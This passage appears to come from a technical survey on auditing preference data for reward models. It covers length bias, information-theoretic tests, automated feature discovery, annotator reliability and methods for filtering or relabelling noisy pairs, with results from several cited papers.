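At 50 percent corruption the labels contain no signal, yet DeBERTa's scores still had a rank correlation of 0.39 with response length. This correlation is moderate and leaves most of the ranking unexplained, so Wu overstates it in describing such a model as ordering responses by length. The 0.39 also isn't directly comparable to the 0.16 Wu cites for the uncorrupted model, which is an ordinary correlation and depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order. The ordinary correlation rose to 0.29 at 30 percent corruption, then fell to 0.15 at 50 percent.

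A model can't learn a preference for length from randomly shuffled labels. The preference more likely comes from the pretrained model and remained when training added nothing useful. Measuring the correlation with length before training would test this. A developer who finds that a reward model favors long answers should check whether models trained on shuffled labels do too before blaming the annotators.

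### Reading a flat learning curve

A flat curve can mean that there is nothing to learn, that the model can't learn it, or that the model has already learned it. The height of the curve and the agreement between annotators help to tell these apart.

| Flat curve | Other evidence | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near 50% | Fewer than about 2,000 pairs | Too early to tell |
| Near 50% | Annotators agree well with each other | The model is too weak, or lacks an input it needs |
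| Near 50% | Annotators agree only with themselves | Opposite tastes cancel out, and the model needs the annotator's identity |
| Near 50% | Annotators agree with neither themselves nor each other | No signal |
| Above 50% but well below the ceiling | A larger model does better | The smaller model has learned all it can |
| Close to the ceiling | A larger model does no better | The signal is exhausted |

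Dataset E produces the second row when the model is small. Similarly, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters stayed near chance on a task that larger models learned.

A bug in the training code can also keep accuracy at 50 percent. To rule this out, the developer can relabel the same pairs so that the longer response always wins. Any working setup should learn this rule quickly. If accuracy still stays at 50 percent, the problem is in the training setup rather than the annotators' choices.

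An accuracy curve can level off before the signal is exhausted. Log loss can keep falling after that as the model's probabilities improve, so it is the better guide to when to stop buying labels. Even when both curves are flat, they describe only prompts like those in the dataset. If the dataset is about cooking, another 10,000 cooking pairs may add nothing, while 1,000 pairs about medicine would add signal.

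## Finding out what the signal consists of

Dataset C scored higher than dataset A on agreement, retests and usable information, but its annotators choose the longer response 90 percent of the time. A model trained on it would learn to write long answers and would learn nothing about quality.

No statistic computed from the file alone can show whether the signal is the intended one. Suppose a second developer wants long answers, perhaps as test material for a summarizing tool, and buys an identical file. The labels suit this developer and are useless to the first, but any statistic computed from the file is the same for both. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* argues more generally that even a complete map of causes would leave open which links between a feature and the label are legitimate, because that depends on what the data are supposed to measure.

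The developer therefore needs something beyond the dataset, which can be a suspicion about a particular feature or evidence such as rewritten responses or labels from a second group of annotators.

### Hiding part of the input

If you suspect the signal is length, the quickest test is to pick the longer response in every pair and count how often that choice matches the label. It matches in 90 percent of pairs in dataset C and 50 percent in A. A small model trained on the difference in word counts can also detect more complex patterns, such as a preference for longer answers up to a certain point.

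The length difference should be the first response's length minus the second's, in the order the model sees them. If it is the chosen response's length minus the rejected one's, a model that also sees the text can work out which response won.

Conditional usable information measures what the text adds once a model already has the feature, Φ:

I_V(X → Y | Φ) = H_V(Y | Φ) − H_V(Y | Φ, X)

Measuring how much signal the text adds to a feature such as length takes two training runs, one on the feature alone and one on the feature together with the text. The difference between their log losses is the amount the text adds. In dataset A, length alone gives 0 bits and the text adds 0.278 bits. In dataset C, length alone gives 0.531 bits and the text adds nothing.

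Length may still drive the preferences even if it scores zero on its own. Suppose half the prompts ask for a brief answer and half for a detailed one, and annotators always choose the response whose length fits the request. Length alone predicts nothing, and neither does the prompt, but together they give the full 1 bit. *Towards Formalizing Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) uses a framework that separates such cases by dividing the information two inputs hold about a label into what is unique to each, what both contain (redundant information) and what only the combination provides (synergistic information). In this example, all the information is synergistic. The text would appear to add a full bit "beyond length", even though annotators chose every response for its length.

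### The tests in *Data Checklist*

Zhang and colleagues turn these comparisons into ten pass-or-fail tests, two for each of five quantities. One test passes when the quantity is above 0.01 bits, the same threshold as before, and the other passes when it is below. The last column gives their results for length in SHP, the Reddit dataset, using T5-base.

| Quantity | Passes if above | Passes if below | Length in SHP |
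|---|---|---|---|
| Information in the whole input | Viability | Unviability | 0.117 |
| Information in the feature alone | Applicability | Inapplicability | 0.066 |
| Information in the input with the feature removed | Non-exclusivity | Exclusivity | 0.031 |
| What the input adds once the feature is known | Insufficiency | Sufficiency | 0.069 |
| What the input adds to the version with the feature removed | Necessity | Redundancy | 0.073 |

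Length alone gives T5-base 0.066 bits, more than half of what it gets from the full text. The text adds another 0.069 bits once length is known, so length is only part of the signal.

These two parts add up to 0.135 bits, more than the 0.117 in the whole. The reason is in the definition of conditional information. Adding the two formulas cancels the middle term:

[H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Φ)] + [H_V(Y | Φ) − H_V(Y | Φ, X)] = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Φ, X)

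The sum is therefore the information in the text and an explicit length figure together, while 0.117 is the information in the text alone. The two would be equal for a predictor with unlimited computing power, because it could compute the length from the text. T5-base is bad at counting, so the length figure adds information that the model could not easily extract from the text.

Some of the 0.018-bit difference may also be error. The third and fifth rows of the table should add up to at least 0.117 bits, because a model can always ignore extra input, but they add up to only 0.104. The estimates must be off by at least 0.013 bits between them, which is more than the 0.01-bit threshold for passing or failing a test. Results this close to the threshold need several training runs.

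Length is also hard to remove cleanly from a text. Zhang and colleagues repeat the shorter response until it is as long as the other one. But the repetition marks which response was shorter, so a model could still use length. The repetition could also confuse the model, and it destroys any interaction between length and the prompt. The 0.031 bits in the third row could therefore be too high or too low.

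For the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data, length alone gives 0.037 bits and the text adds 0.079. Zhang and colleagues conclude that length matters more in data from the web than in data from paid annotators. This is plausible, but they compared only one dataset of each kind, and the two differ in many other ways.

Another test was whether people prefer rarer words. Word rarity gives only 0.006 bits across SHP, which is below the threshold, but it exceeds the threshold in some specialist forums, such as those for science and car questions. A feature can therefore look irrelevant on average and still matter in part of a dataset.

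Using a list of 1,383 profane words, Zhang and colleagues found that the profanity in two responses helps to predict which one annotators judged less harmful, but doesn't contain all the information. They consider this desirable. The data should reflect profanity because it is an obvious kind of harm, but shouldn't treat harm as only a matter of vocabulary. Length was also useful but insufficient, yet they call it an artifact. Since the two tests produced the same pattern, the difference in treatment comes from a view of what harmlessness and helpfulness mean.

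The result also depends on the threshold. In a dataset of hateful and offensive tweets, a set of offensive words gives 0.563 of the 0.649 available bits. The rest of the text adds only 0.086 bits, so it counts as informative at a threshold of 0.01 but not at 0.1. Zhang and colleagues suggest the stricter threshold for anyone who wants no single feature to dominate.

In their language test, the non-English text in UltraFeedback contained 0.0003 bits, against 0.0247 for the whole dataset. They conclude that UltraFeedback is in practice an English dataset. But T5-base was trained mostly on English text, so the result may partly reflect its limited ability to process other languages, and a multilingual model might extract more.

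### Responses without their prompts

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how much a strong public reward model depends on the prompt. They took response pairs from two of its training datasets, replaced each prompt with others from the same dataset, and recalculated the difference between the two responses' scores. The differences stayed centered around their original values, even though a good answer to one question may be a poor answer to another.

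The training loss allows a model to learn which response won from the responses alone, because most pairs of responses appear with only one prompt.

Mao and colleagues split a reward into a prompt-free part, which depends only on the response, and a prompt-related part:

r(x, y) = r₁(x, y) + r₂(y)

The prompt-free gap between two responses is the amount that, when subtracted from their reward gap under every prompt, leaves an average preference probability of 50 percent. Suppose the reward gap is 3 with the original prompt, 2 with a second prompt and 1 with a third, all equally likely. The prompt-free gap is 2, because subtracting it leaves 1, 0 and −1, which correspond to probabilities of 73, 50 and 27 percent and average 50. So 2 of the 3 points under the original prompt have nothing to do with the question. Averaging the rewards directly would be simpler, but a few extreme scores could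 then outweigh a preference that holds for nearly every prompt.

To test whether the prompt-free part picks up shortcuts, the researchers built a version of SHP in which the longer response won 80 percent of the time. During ordinary training, the prompt-free gap grew quickly for pairs where the longer response had won and shrank for the others, as expected if the model was learning to prefer longer responses. Prioritizing pairs with small prompt-free gaps raised the model's average on RewardBench from 50.6 to 55.8 percent.

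In a second experiment, they copied SHP pairs, reversed the labels on the copies, and added a request for the longest or shortest possible answer to the copied prompts so that the reversed labels made sense. A model that used the prompts could have learned from both versions, but ordinary training produced a model that tended to favor the responses SHP users had rejected. It scored 46.4 percent on RewardBench, compared with 52.0 percent for a model trained only on the original pairs.

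A large prompt-free part is not always a fault, because a clear, accurate and polite answer beats a garbled one under almost any prompt. Responses also reveal a lot about their prompts. An answer that begins "For a trip to Rome under $1,000" makes the question fairly obvious. Movva and colleagues suggest this may be why adding the prompt did not improve their predictions of the label. The split also assumes that the two parts add up. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for every model, so they don't use the prompt-related part as a score by itself.

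### The beginnings of responses

A developer can also cut off the ends of responses and see how much signal remains. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained two-billion-parameter reward models on three public datasets after truncating every response.

| Share of each response kept | Skywork | UltraFeedback | RLHFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 75.9% | 73.9% | 66.0% |
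| 50% | 75.9% | 73.3% | 72.2% |
| 40% | 76.4% | 71.9% | 69.7% |
| 33% | 70.0% | 70.2% | 62.4% |
| 25% | 69.9% | 63.6% | 55.6% |

Keeping only the first half of each response lowered accuracy on RewardBench little or not at all. On UltraFeedback's own test pairs, average accuracy was 88 percent with full responses and 70.5 percent with only the first tenth, so the first tenth was enough for more than half of the improvement over chance.

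Qi and colleagues conclude that the signal is concentrated in the early tokens, but it may be more accurate to say that the early tokens are enough to predict the winner. A response that begins with a wrong answer usually continues badly, so the later text may have influenced the annotator even if it adds little to the accuracy of a model's prediction based on the opening.

Accuracy also changed substantially within categories, which the totals don't show. With 40 percent of each Skywork response kept, accuracy fell from 81 to 70 percent on chat questions and rose from 70 to 81 percent on reasoning. RLHFlow's overall gain comes almost entirely from a 24-point increase on reasoning, which is large enough to be worth checking with other seeds.

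This test cannot detect a preference for length. Cutting every response to 40 percent of its length leaves the longer one longer, so dataset C would keep all 0.531 bits. A developer could compare the result with a second version of the test that cuts both responses to the same number of words, which would remove the difference in length.

### Finding features nobody thought of

All these tests need a suspect. Movva and colleagues developed a way to find suspects automatically, in three steps:

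1. They convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This small network learns 32 features and describes each pair with about four of them.
2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the responses, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if these judgments correlate significantly with the autoencoder's values.
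3. A regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning when the difference in word count stays the same.

The first two steps identify the *measurable* preferences without using the labels. These are the ways in which the paired responses differ, so annotators could express an opinion about them. The third step identifies the *expressed* preferences, which are the features that predict what annotators chose.

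Across seven datasets, the features predicted labels with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model. Chance is 0.5, so the readable features account for about two thirds of the reward model's advantage over chance. Some of the remaining third may come from errors in the autoencoder's summary, and some from qualities that embeddings miss. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness, so their method would probably find nothing in dataset E.

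The descriptions seem to reflect annotators' reasons. In Community Alignment, some annotators explained their choices in writing, and 60 percent of these explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33 percent for randomly chosen inactive features.

| Dataset | Feature of a response | Change in win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (user votes) | Refuses the request | −31 |
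| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Anthropic's data | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| Anthropic's data | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on controversial topics | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit (SHP) | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |

Preferences conflict between datasets. Anthropic's annotators favored responses that turned down unethical requests, while LMArena's users voted against refusals. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in Anthropic's data. Many developers mix these datasets, which trains a model on contradictory preferences unless the input identifies the dataset each pair came from.

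The result for sustainability shows how a feature can mislead. Three quarters of Community Alignment's annotators placed themselves in the political center or on the left, so hostility to environmental concerns probably doesn't explain the result. The researchers read the pairs and found that the prompts had nothing to do with sustainability. Annotators were probably rejecting irrelevant advice. A reward model could still learn to penalize mentions of sustainability, even when a user asks about it.

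To test whether the preference against refusals affected training, Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of up to 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the feature was strongest, then retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent, where guessing would give 25 percent, and its other scores did not clearly change. The gain is 37 percentage points, though the paper's abstract gives it as 37 percent. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the model's behavior changed with it. The final score is still poor, so other unsafe preferences probably remain.

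The same features can reveal disagreement like that in dataset D. Community Alignment identifies its annotators, and the feature they disagreed on most was whether a response used paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18 percent preferred paragraphs.

### Auditing a suspect feature

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* studied judgments that people had made for their own purposes, such as upvotes on stories and decisions to accept papers. It applied a series of tests to each candidate feature, and each test rules out one explanation under one assumption. Several of these tests would work on preference pairs.

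| Test | Sign of a problem | Why the sign may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the words in each response | The feature still predicts the label, so it reflects length or vocabulary | Some good qualities, such as citing specific laws, also survive |
| Compare pairs that are alike in length or topic | The signal disappears | Holding length fixed may also remove real differences in detail |
| Fit on one period or source, test on another | The link weakens or reverses | People's standards may really differ |
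| Train a classifier on short strings of characters | The feature tracks the classifier's score, so it may reflect how someone collected the data | Style and quality may go together |

Shuffling the words in each response would leave all 0.531 bits of signal in dataset C, where the preference depends only on length. In dataset A, it would destroy most of what makes one response better than the other.

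At the end of the series, a language model classifies each feature as measuring either the quality of the work or its context. Developers may prefer to do this themselves, since it determines which features count as spurious.

For upvotes on short stories, removing the influence of about 70 spurious features lowered the full model's AUC from 0.79 to 0.74, and the researchers estimated that further removals would lower it to about 0.73. Most of the signal therefore did not depend on any shortcut they could identify. They also recalculated the results for every task in bits instead of AUC, and the models' ranking stayed the same in 40 of 47 cases.

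### When the suspect is a good reason

In real data, better answers are often longer. Suppose the better response is also the longer one in 80 percent of pairs, and annotators choose the better response 90 percent of the time without considering length. They will choose the longer response in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 percent of pairs, and a model given only length will extract 0.173 bits. A positive length test therefore doesn't show that annotators cared about length. Their choices in the other 20 percent of pairs, where the better response is shorter, would show whether they did.

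Some datasets contain almost no pairs in which the better response is the shorter one. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 lawyers to compare legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three levels of quality. The better document was longer in 99.3 percent of comparisons. The lawyers preferred the better document 66.9 percent of the time, which could reflect its quality, its length or both.

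The researchers therefore created the missing pairs. They kept each excellent document and had the model rewrite the weaker one so that it was longer than the excellent one by as much as it had been shorter. If the excellent document had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the new version had about 1,400. Twelve of the lawyers judged 300 of these altered pairs after judging the originals. The excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3 to 43.7 percent.

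To separate the two influences, Yang and colleagues assume that being longer helps a document exactly as much as being shorter hurts it:

win rate when longer = 50% + Q + L

win rate when shorter = 50% + Q − L

L is the part associated with length and Q is everything else. The same calculation works for the invented datasets.

| Data | Better one is longer | Better one is shorter | Q, in points | L, in points |
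|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 80% | 80% | 30 | 0 |
| Dataset C | 90% | 10% | 0 | 40 |
| JudgmentBench | 70.3% | 43.7% | 7.0 | 13.3 |

Length accounts for about 66 percent of the margin by which the excellent documents originally beat chance (13.3 of 20.3 points). With only twelve lawyers, the share could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 94 percent.

This share is not necessarily a bias. Lawyers value attention to exceptions and awkward details, and covering these takes space. The rewritten documents may also have gained useful content as they grew longer, in which case some of L is quality. However, the size of the difference in length hardly mattered in the original comparisons. The better document won 64.0 percent of the time when the lengths were closest and 65.7 percent when they were furthest apart. If lawyers had been rewarding extra content, we might expect a steadier rise. Yang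 and colleagues suggest that the lawyers may have responded to which document was longer rather than by how much.

A more decisive experiment would be to pad the weaker response with words that add nothing, or shorten the better one without losing content, and have other annotators confirm that the substance is unchanged. If choices still shifted, length itself would be the cause. The developer would then have to decide whether a preference for length is acceptable, which depends on the product. It might be tolerable in a tool for reviewing contracts but unwanted in a chatbot for phones.

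### What causal methods require

Causal methods try to predict what people would choose if one feature changed and the rest stayed the same. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) sets out conditions under which ordinary preference data can support such predictions. Two conditions that often fail are that the relevant features occur in every combination and that no unrecorded factor influences both which pairs people see and what they choose.

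JudgmentBench's original comparisons come close to violating the first condition, because the better document was almost never the shorter one. Strong correlations are a problem even when every combination occurs. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar created labels from UltraFeedback's ratings, using a formula that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction following a weight of three quarters. They then varied how strongly the two ratings correlated in the training data.

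| Correlation in training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on similar test pairs | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy when the correlation is negative | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

Accuracy hardly changed on similar test pairs, so a developer using an ordinary test set would see little sign of trouble. But it fell by almost 7 points on pairs where a response that did well on one quality tended to do badly on the other. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so this problem is not confined to extreme cases.

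The second condition can fail when people write their own prompts. Medical experts, for instance, may ask more specialized questions than other users and prefer more technical answers. A model could then learn to predict that everyone who asks a specialized question prefers technical answers, including a worried patient.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated this with Anthropic's data, which has helpfulness judgments for one set of prompts and harmlessness judgments for another. They used a version with artificial labels for both goals on every pair, and gave the models the goal that each label reflected. When each goal appeared only with its own prompts in training, accuracy on the opposite combination was just below 55 percent for all three model designs. Mixing the prompts improved every design. A model with a separate output for each goal did better than a standard one, and training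 it to remove clues about the goal from its internal representation helped further, especially when there was little mixing.

A developer rarely knows what each annotator was trying to judge, but assigning prompts to annotators at random removes this kind of confounding without that knowledge. If users have to write their own prompts, the developer can have other people judge some of the same pairs. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar likewise expect more from changing how developers collect data than from new model designs, and they recommend deliberately varying features that normally occur together.

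### Patterns too faint for a reader

Reading a sample of pairs to look for unwanted traits will miss some patterns. Suppose a phrase raises a response's win rate from 50 to 53 percent. Someone who reads 100 pairs in which one response contains the phrase would expect it to win 53 times, give or take 10, and would notice nothing unusual. In 10,000 such pairs, 5,300 wins is six standard deviations above an even split, so a model could easily learn the preference. The phrase carries only 0.0026 bits per pair, well below the threshold in *Data Checklist*.

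Many faint preferences of this kind could add up to a recognizable trait. For example, if an AI judge slightly favors its own writing style, the chosen responses will contain more of its habits, even though each pair looks like two ordinary answers. A developer who knows which model wrote each response can test for this by predicting the labels from the models' identities alone. If the identities are unknown, a classifier trained on short strings of characters may still detect traces of them.

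*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* tested its audit by planting artifacts. One was a footnote mark added to 55 percent of successful jokes and 15 percent of unsuccessful ones. The audit caught every planted artifact, which suggests it can detect marks this common. This is weaker evidence that it could detect a preference spread thinly over thousands of word choices, none of which would stand out in a list of features.

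When nobody can identify the pairs that carry a signal, the developer can examine trained models instead of the data. The developer trains one small model on the real labels and several others on shuffled labels, then uses them all to score responses on subjects the dataset doesn't cover. If the model trained on the real labels consistently favors different responses from the others, the difference must come from the labels.

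## Deciding which pairs to keep, relabel or drop

A developer who finds noise in a dataset may want to repair it pair by pair. Movva and colleagues reversed labels according to one named feature, but most methods give every pair a score that doesn't show what is wrong with it. The developer can then drop the lowest-scoring pairs, swap their labels, give them less weight in training or pay for new labels. This cleaning has improved models in several experiments, though often only slightly. It can also remove real disagreement between annotators and make the dataset look far more consistent than they were.

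### Scoring one pair

PVI, the number of bits a trained model gains on one label, is the simplest score. To score every pair with a model that hasn't trained on it, the developer can split the data into five parts, train on four, score the fifth, and repeat until every pair has a score.

An ensemble of reward models gives a steadier score than a single model. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's data in different random orders. For about 25 percent of pairs, the average reward margin was negative, so the rejected response scored higher. In one pair with a margin near zero, a user wants a running routine. One response asks "What kind of running are you interested in?" and the other asks what kind of program the user is looking for.

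A public reward model can replace the ensemble, as in *When Data is the Algorithm*. In four of the five datasets the paper compares, the model scored the chosen response higher than the rejected one in only 70 to 80 percent of pairs.

Influence functions estimate how leaving out a pair would change the loss on a validation set, without retraining. The simplest version is a product of two gradients:

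influence = (gradient of the validation loss) · (gradient of the loss on the pair)

A gradient lists how the loss responds to a small change in each of the model's parameters. If the gradients for a preference pair and the validation set point the same way, their dot product is positive, and a training step on the pair also lowers the validation loss. More exact versions correct for the curvature of the loss, and some papers reverse the sign.

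The validation set determines which pairs count as helpful. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested whether influence scores could find training labels they had reversed to favor long answers. They used a validation set in which the chosen responses were short and helpful. The scores detected the reversed labels with an AUC of 0.80, and as few as 50 validation pairs were enough. The AUC fell to 0.62 when the validation pairs came from a different dataset.

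Another method, *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026), compares each pair with its neighbors. A language model assigns a probability to the pair's recorded label, first without context and then after seeing a similar pair with its label. The change in log-probability shows whether the neighbor supports the label. Song and colleagues average this change over the 15 nearest neighbors, compare the result with the neighbors' own averages, and flag pairs at both extremes. A very low value means that the neighbors contradict the label, while a very high one usually means that the model gave the label a low probability until it saw the examples.

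If several annotators judged each pair, the developer can estimate how reliable each one is. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, assume that every pair has one true label t, which may be a tie. They give each annotator j a table C_j of the probabilities of each answer for each true label. The probability that t is the true label is then

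P(t | labels) ∝ π_t × C_1(t, y_1) × C_2(t, y_2) × …

where π_t is the overall frequency of t and y_j is annotator j's answer. The method alternates between estimating the true labels and updating the tables until they settle.

Suppose there are no ties, one annotator is right 90 percent of the time, and two others are each right 60 percent of the time. The first chooses response 1, and the others choose response 2. The probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if response 1 is better and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if response 2 is better, so response 1 has an 80 percent chance of being better even though it lost the vote.

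| Score | What it needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| PVI | A model to train | Five training runs with a five-way split |
| Ensemble margin | Several reward models | Ten training runs for Wang and colleagues |
| Public reward model | A model whose taste suits the purpose | One pass per response |
| Influence | A trained model and a small set of trusted labels | 11.1 hours for 100,000 pairs with the compressed method of Min and colleagues |
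| Neighbors | A language model and software that finds similar prompts | 9.7 GPU-hours for 160,800 pairs in the work of Song and colleagues |
| Annotator reliability | Annotator numbers and several labels per pair | Little computing, but several times as many labels |

### What a low score can mean

A pair can score low because the annotator mislabeled it by accident, the annotator holds a minority view, the two responses are nearly equal, or the model is too weak to detect the reason for the choice. The score alone doesn't distinguish these causes, but having people label the pair again or scoring it with a larger model can help.

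| Cause | Same annotator, asked again | Other annotators | Larger model | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Usually reverses the choice | Mostly disagree with the label | Score stays low | Correct or drop |
| Minority view | Repeats the choice | Mostly disagree with the label | Score stays low | Keep, with the annotator's identity |
| Close call | Reverses it about half the time | Split | Score depends on which way the label fell | Keep, and train on the share of votes |
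| Weak model | Repeats the choice | Mostly agree with the label | Score rises | Keep |

In dataset A, even a perfectly trained model gives a negative PVI to the fifth of pairs in which the annotator chose the worse response. Those pairs are not unusual. If the annotators judged the whole dataset again, 80 percent of the labels on those pairs would flip, and a mostly different fifth of the dataset would score below zero.

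Suppose the developer drops the negative pairs, leaving only pairs in which the annotator chose the better response. Kappa rises from 0.36 to 1, and usable information rises from 0.278 to 1 bit per label. A model trained on the remaining pairs makes the same choices as before but becomes far too confident. The ideal score difference was 1.39 before the filtering, but with unanimous labels the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so no finite difference minimizes it.

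If the fifth of labels that the filter removed were mistakes, a developer may welcome this. But if one person in five sincerely prefers the other response, the filter would make a preference held by 80 percent of people look unanimous. With one label per pair and no annotator IDs, the dataset would look the same in either case.

Filtering can even make random labels learnable. A model trained on dataset B, whose labels are coin flips, will still slightly favor some responses by chance. Dropping the negative pairs removes about half the data, and the remaining labels always match the model's chance preferences. A similar model could learn these labels, so the dataset would appear to contain usable information.

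In dataset E, a small model can't tell which code runs, so its scores are again accidental. If it happens to prefer longer responses, the filter discards half of a perfect dataset and keeps the pairs in which the working code is also longer, which introduces a length confound.

In dataset C, PVI ranks the pairs in nearly the opposite order from the one the developer needs. Pairs where the annotator chose the longer, worse response make up 45 percent of the dataset and score a high 0.85 bits, while pairs where the annotator chose the shorter, better response make up 5 percent and score −2.32 bits. A PVI filter would drop that 5 percent, although those pairs are the best evidence of quality in the dataset. Influence scores could reverse the ranking if the developer had a small validation set with trustworthy labels, because training on the labels that favor longer, worse responses would increase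 the validation loss.

### The first filtering experiments

In 2024, Wang and colleagues sorted the training pairs by average margin, divided them into ten groups, and trained a reward model on each. The models trained on the lowest two groups did worse than chance on the validation set, and those trained on the next two were close to chance. Swapping the labels in the lowest two groups made them useful. The group with the highest margins was not the best to train on, apparently because its models quickly learned superficial patterns.

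They also sorted the validation pairs by margin and had GPT-4 label them. Its labels matched the original ones for 16 percent of the 500 pairs with the lowest margins, 54 percent of those with margins near zero and 96 percent of the 500 with the highest.

Dataset A would give much the same results, so the results don't prove that the lowest group is mislabeled. Dataset A's lowest fifth contains only pairs in which the annotator chose the worse response. A model trained on that fifth would pick the worse response every time, and swapping the labels would fix it. The same would happen if the fifth came from people with a sincere minority preference. GPT-4's verdicts add some outside evidence, although GPT-4 may share the majority's taste.

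In *Data Checklist*, Zhang and colleagues dropped pairs with negative PVI, then tuned Mistral-7B with DPO. They measured preference accuracy, which is how often the tuned model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Reward accuracy is how often the chosen response has the higher DPO score, which accounts for the starting model's probabilities.

| Dataset and filter | Pairs | Preference accuracy | Reward accuracy |
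|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness data, all pairs | 43,000 | 60.4% | 72.7% |
| Harmlessness data, negative PVI removed | 35,000 | 64.6% | 73.5% |
| Harmlessness data, random pairs removed | 35,000 | 60.7% | 71.4% |
| UltraFeedback, all pairs | 61,000 | 55.1% | 72.4% |
| UltraFeedback, negative PVI removed | 34,000 | 55.5% | 71.0% |

The first result is fairly convincing because removing the same number of random pairs barely improved preference accuracy. But the gain was 4.2 points on one measure and 0.8 on the other, and DPO trains for reward accuracy. On UltraFeedback, the filter mainly saved compute, since the model did about as well with little more than half the pairs.

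The researchers also divided UltraFeedback into five equal-sized groups by PVI. The middle and upper-middle groups were the most useful for training, and the lowest was the least useful. The PVI scores came from T5-base, which extracted very little from this dataset, so many low scores may reflect the model's weakness.

A filter that ignores the labels avoids turning 80 percent support into unanimity. For example, the same team removed every pair in SHP in which one response was more than twice as long as the other, whichever one had won, leaving 110,000 of 199,000 pairs. Preference accuracy fell by 0.11 points, and the tuned model's average answer shrank from 109 words to 57. Such a filter can lose particular kinds of prompts, since some questions attract answers of very different lengths.

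### Removing pairs or swapping labels

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. Their best method flagged a pair if more than half of six public reward models preferred the rejected response. After tuning Llama 3 8B with DPO on the cleaned data, they scored its answers with a separate reward model.

| Treatment of flagged pairs | Anthropic's data | UltraFeedback | SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
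|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Swap the labels | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Removing the flagged pairs helped on all four datasets, while swapping their labels helped on only one. Yeh and Li read 50 flagged pairs from HelpSteer2 and 50 others. Many flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any product data. Both responses to such a prompt tend to be generic or invented, so a model learns nothing useful from the pair, whichever response is labelled better. Some flagged labels were also correct, so swapping made them wrong.

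The comparison doesn't include random removal, and a reward model may favor data that other reward models selected. Yeh and Li also report a "win-tie rate", for which GPT-4o judged responses to 200 prompts. This rate counts ties as successes, so two identical models would score above 0.5, and a result such as 0.55 isn't evidence of improvement.

No single percentage of pairs seems safe to remove by default. One paper recommends removing 20 to 30 percent of a dataset, based on two methods that let the user set the share. But in half of its eight comparisons, removing 10 percent gave the highest average reward of the four shares tested. On UltraFeedback, removing pairs by reward margin lowered the average reward at every share.

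It should be safer to check each flagged pair before swapping its labels. Song and colleagues flagged 8,500 pairs in HH-RLHF, about 5 percent of the dataset, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare each with its most contradictory neighbor. Gemini found the flagged pair at fault in 32.4 percent of cases, more than twice the 14.9 percent for randomly chosen pairs, but it did not find fault with the remaining two thirds or so.

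They then trained a nine-billion-parameter model with DPO on several versions of the data. Accuracy on the original test labels was 68.45 percent without cleaning, 68.79 percent after removing nearly all the flagged pairs, and 68.96 percent after swapping 2,890 labels and deleting 974 pairs in which Gemini judged both responses faulty. Removing the flagged pairs also discarded 4,969 that Gemini had judged consistent.

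The largest gain is about 44 more correct answers on 8,535 test pairs, based on one full training run per version. The paper also reports a 3.5-point gain on the 142 test pairs whose labels Gemini had reversed, but that is only five pairs. Further runs with five seeds, continued from a shared checkpoint, support a small but real improvement.

### Which pairs are worth most

Influence scores are another way to judge which pairs help. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, sorted 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into thirds by influence and continued training two small models on each third. Loss on 300 test pairs fell steadily only with the middle third, and it rose with the lowest. With the highest third, it fell and then rose again, because the model widened its margins on a few pairs in ways that made it worse on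 many others.

Computing influence scores for those 5,000 pairs took about ten hours with a one-billion-parameter model. The researchers replaced the scores with two quantities that took five minutes in total to compute. The first is the pair's loss under the current model minus its loss under a copy tuned on the validation set. The second is the current model's DPO margin. They kept pairs in the middle range of both.

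The method was applied to several larger models. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred the tuned Llama 3.1 8B to the model it was tuned from on UltraFeedback's test prompts.

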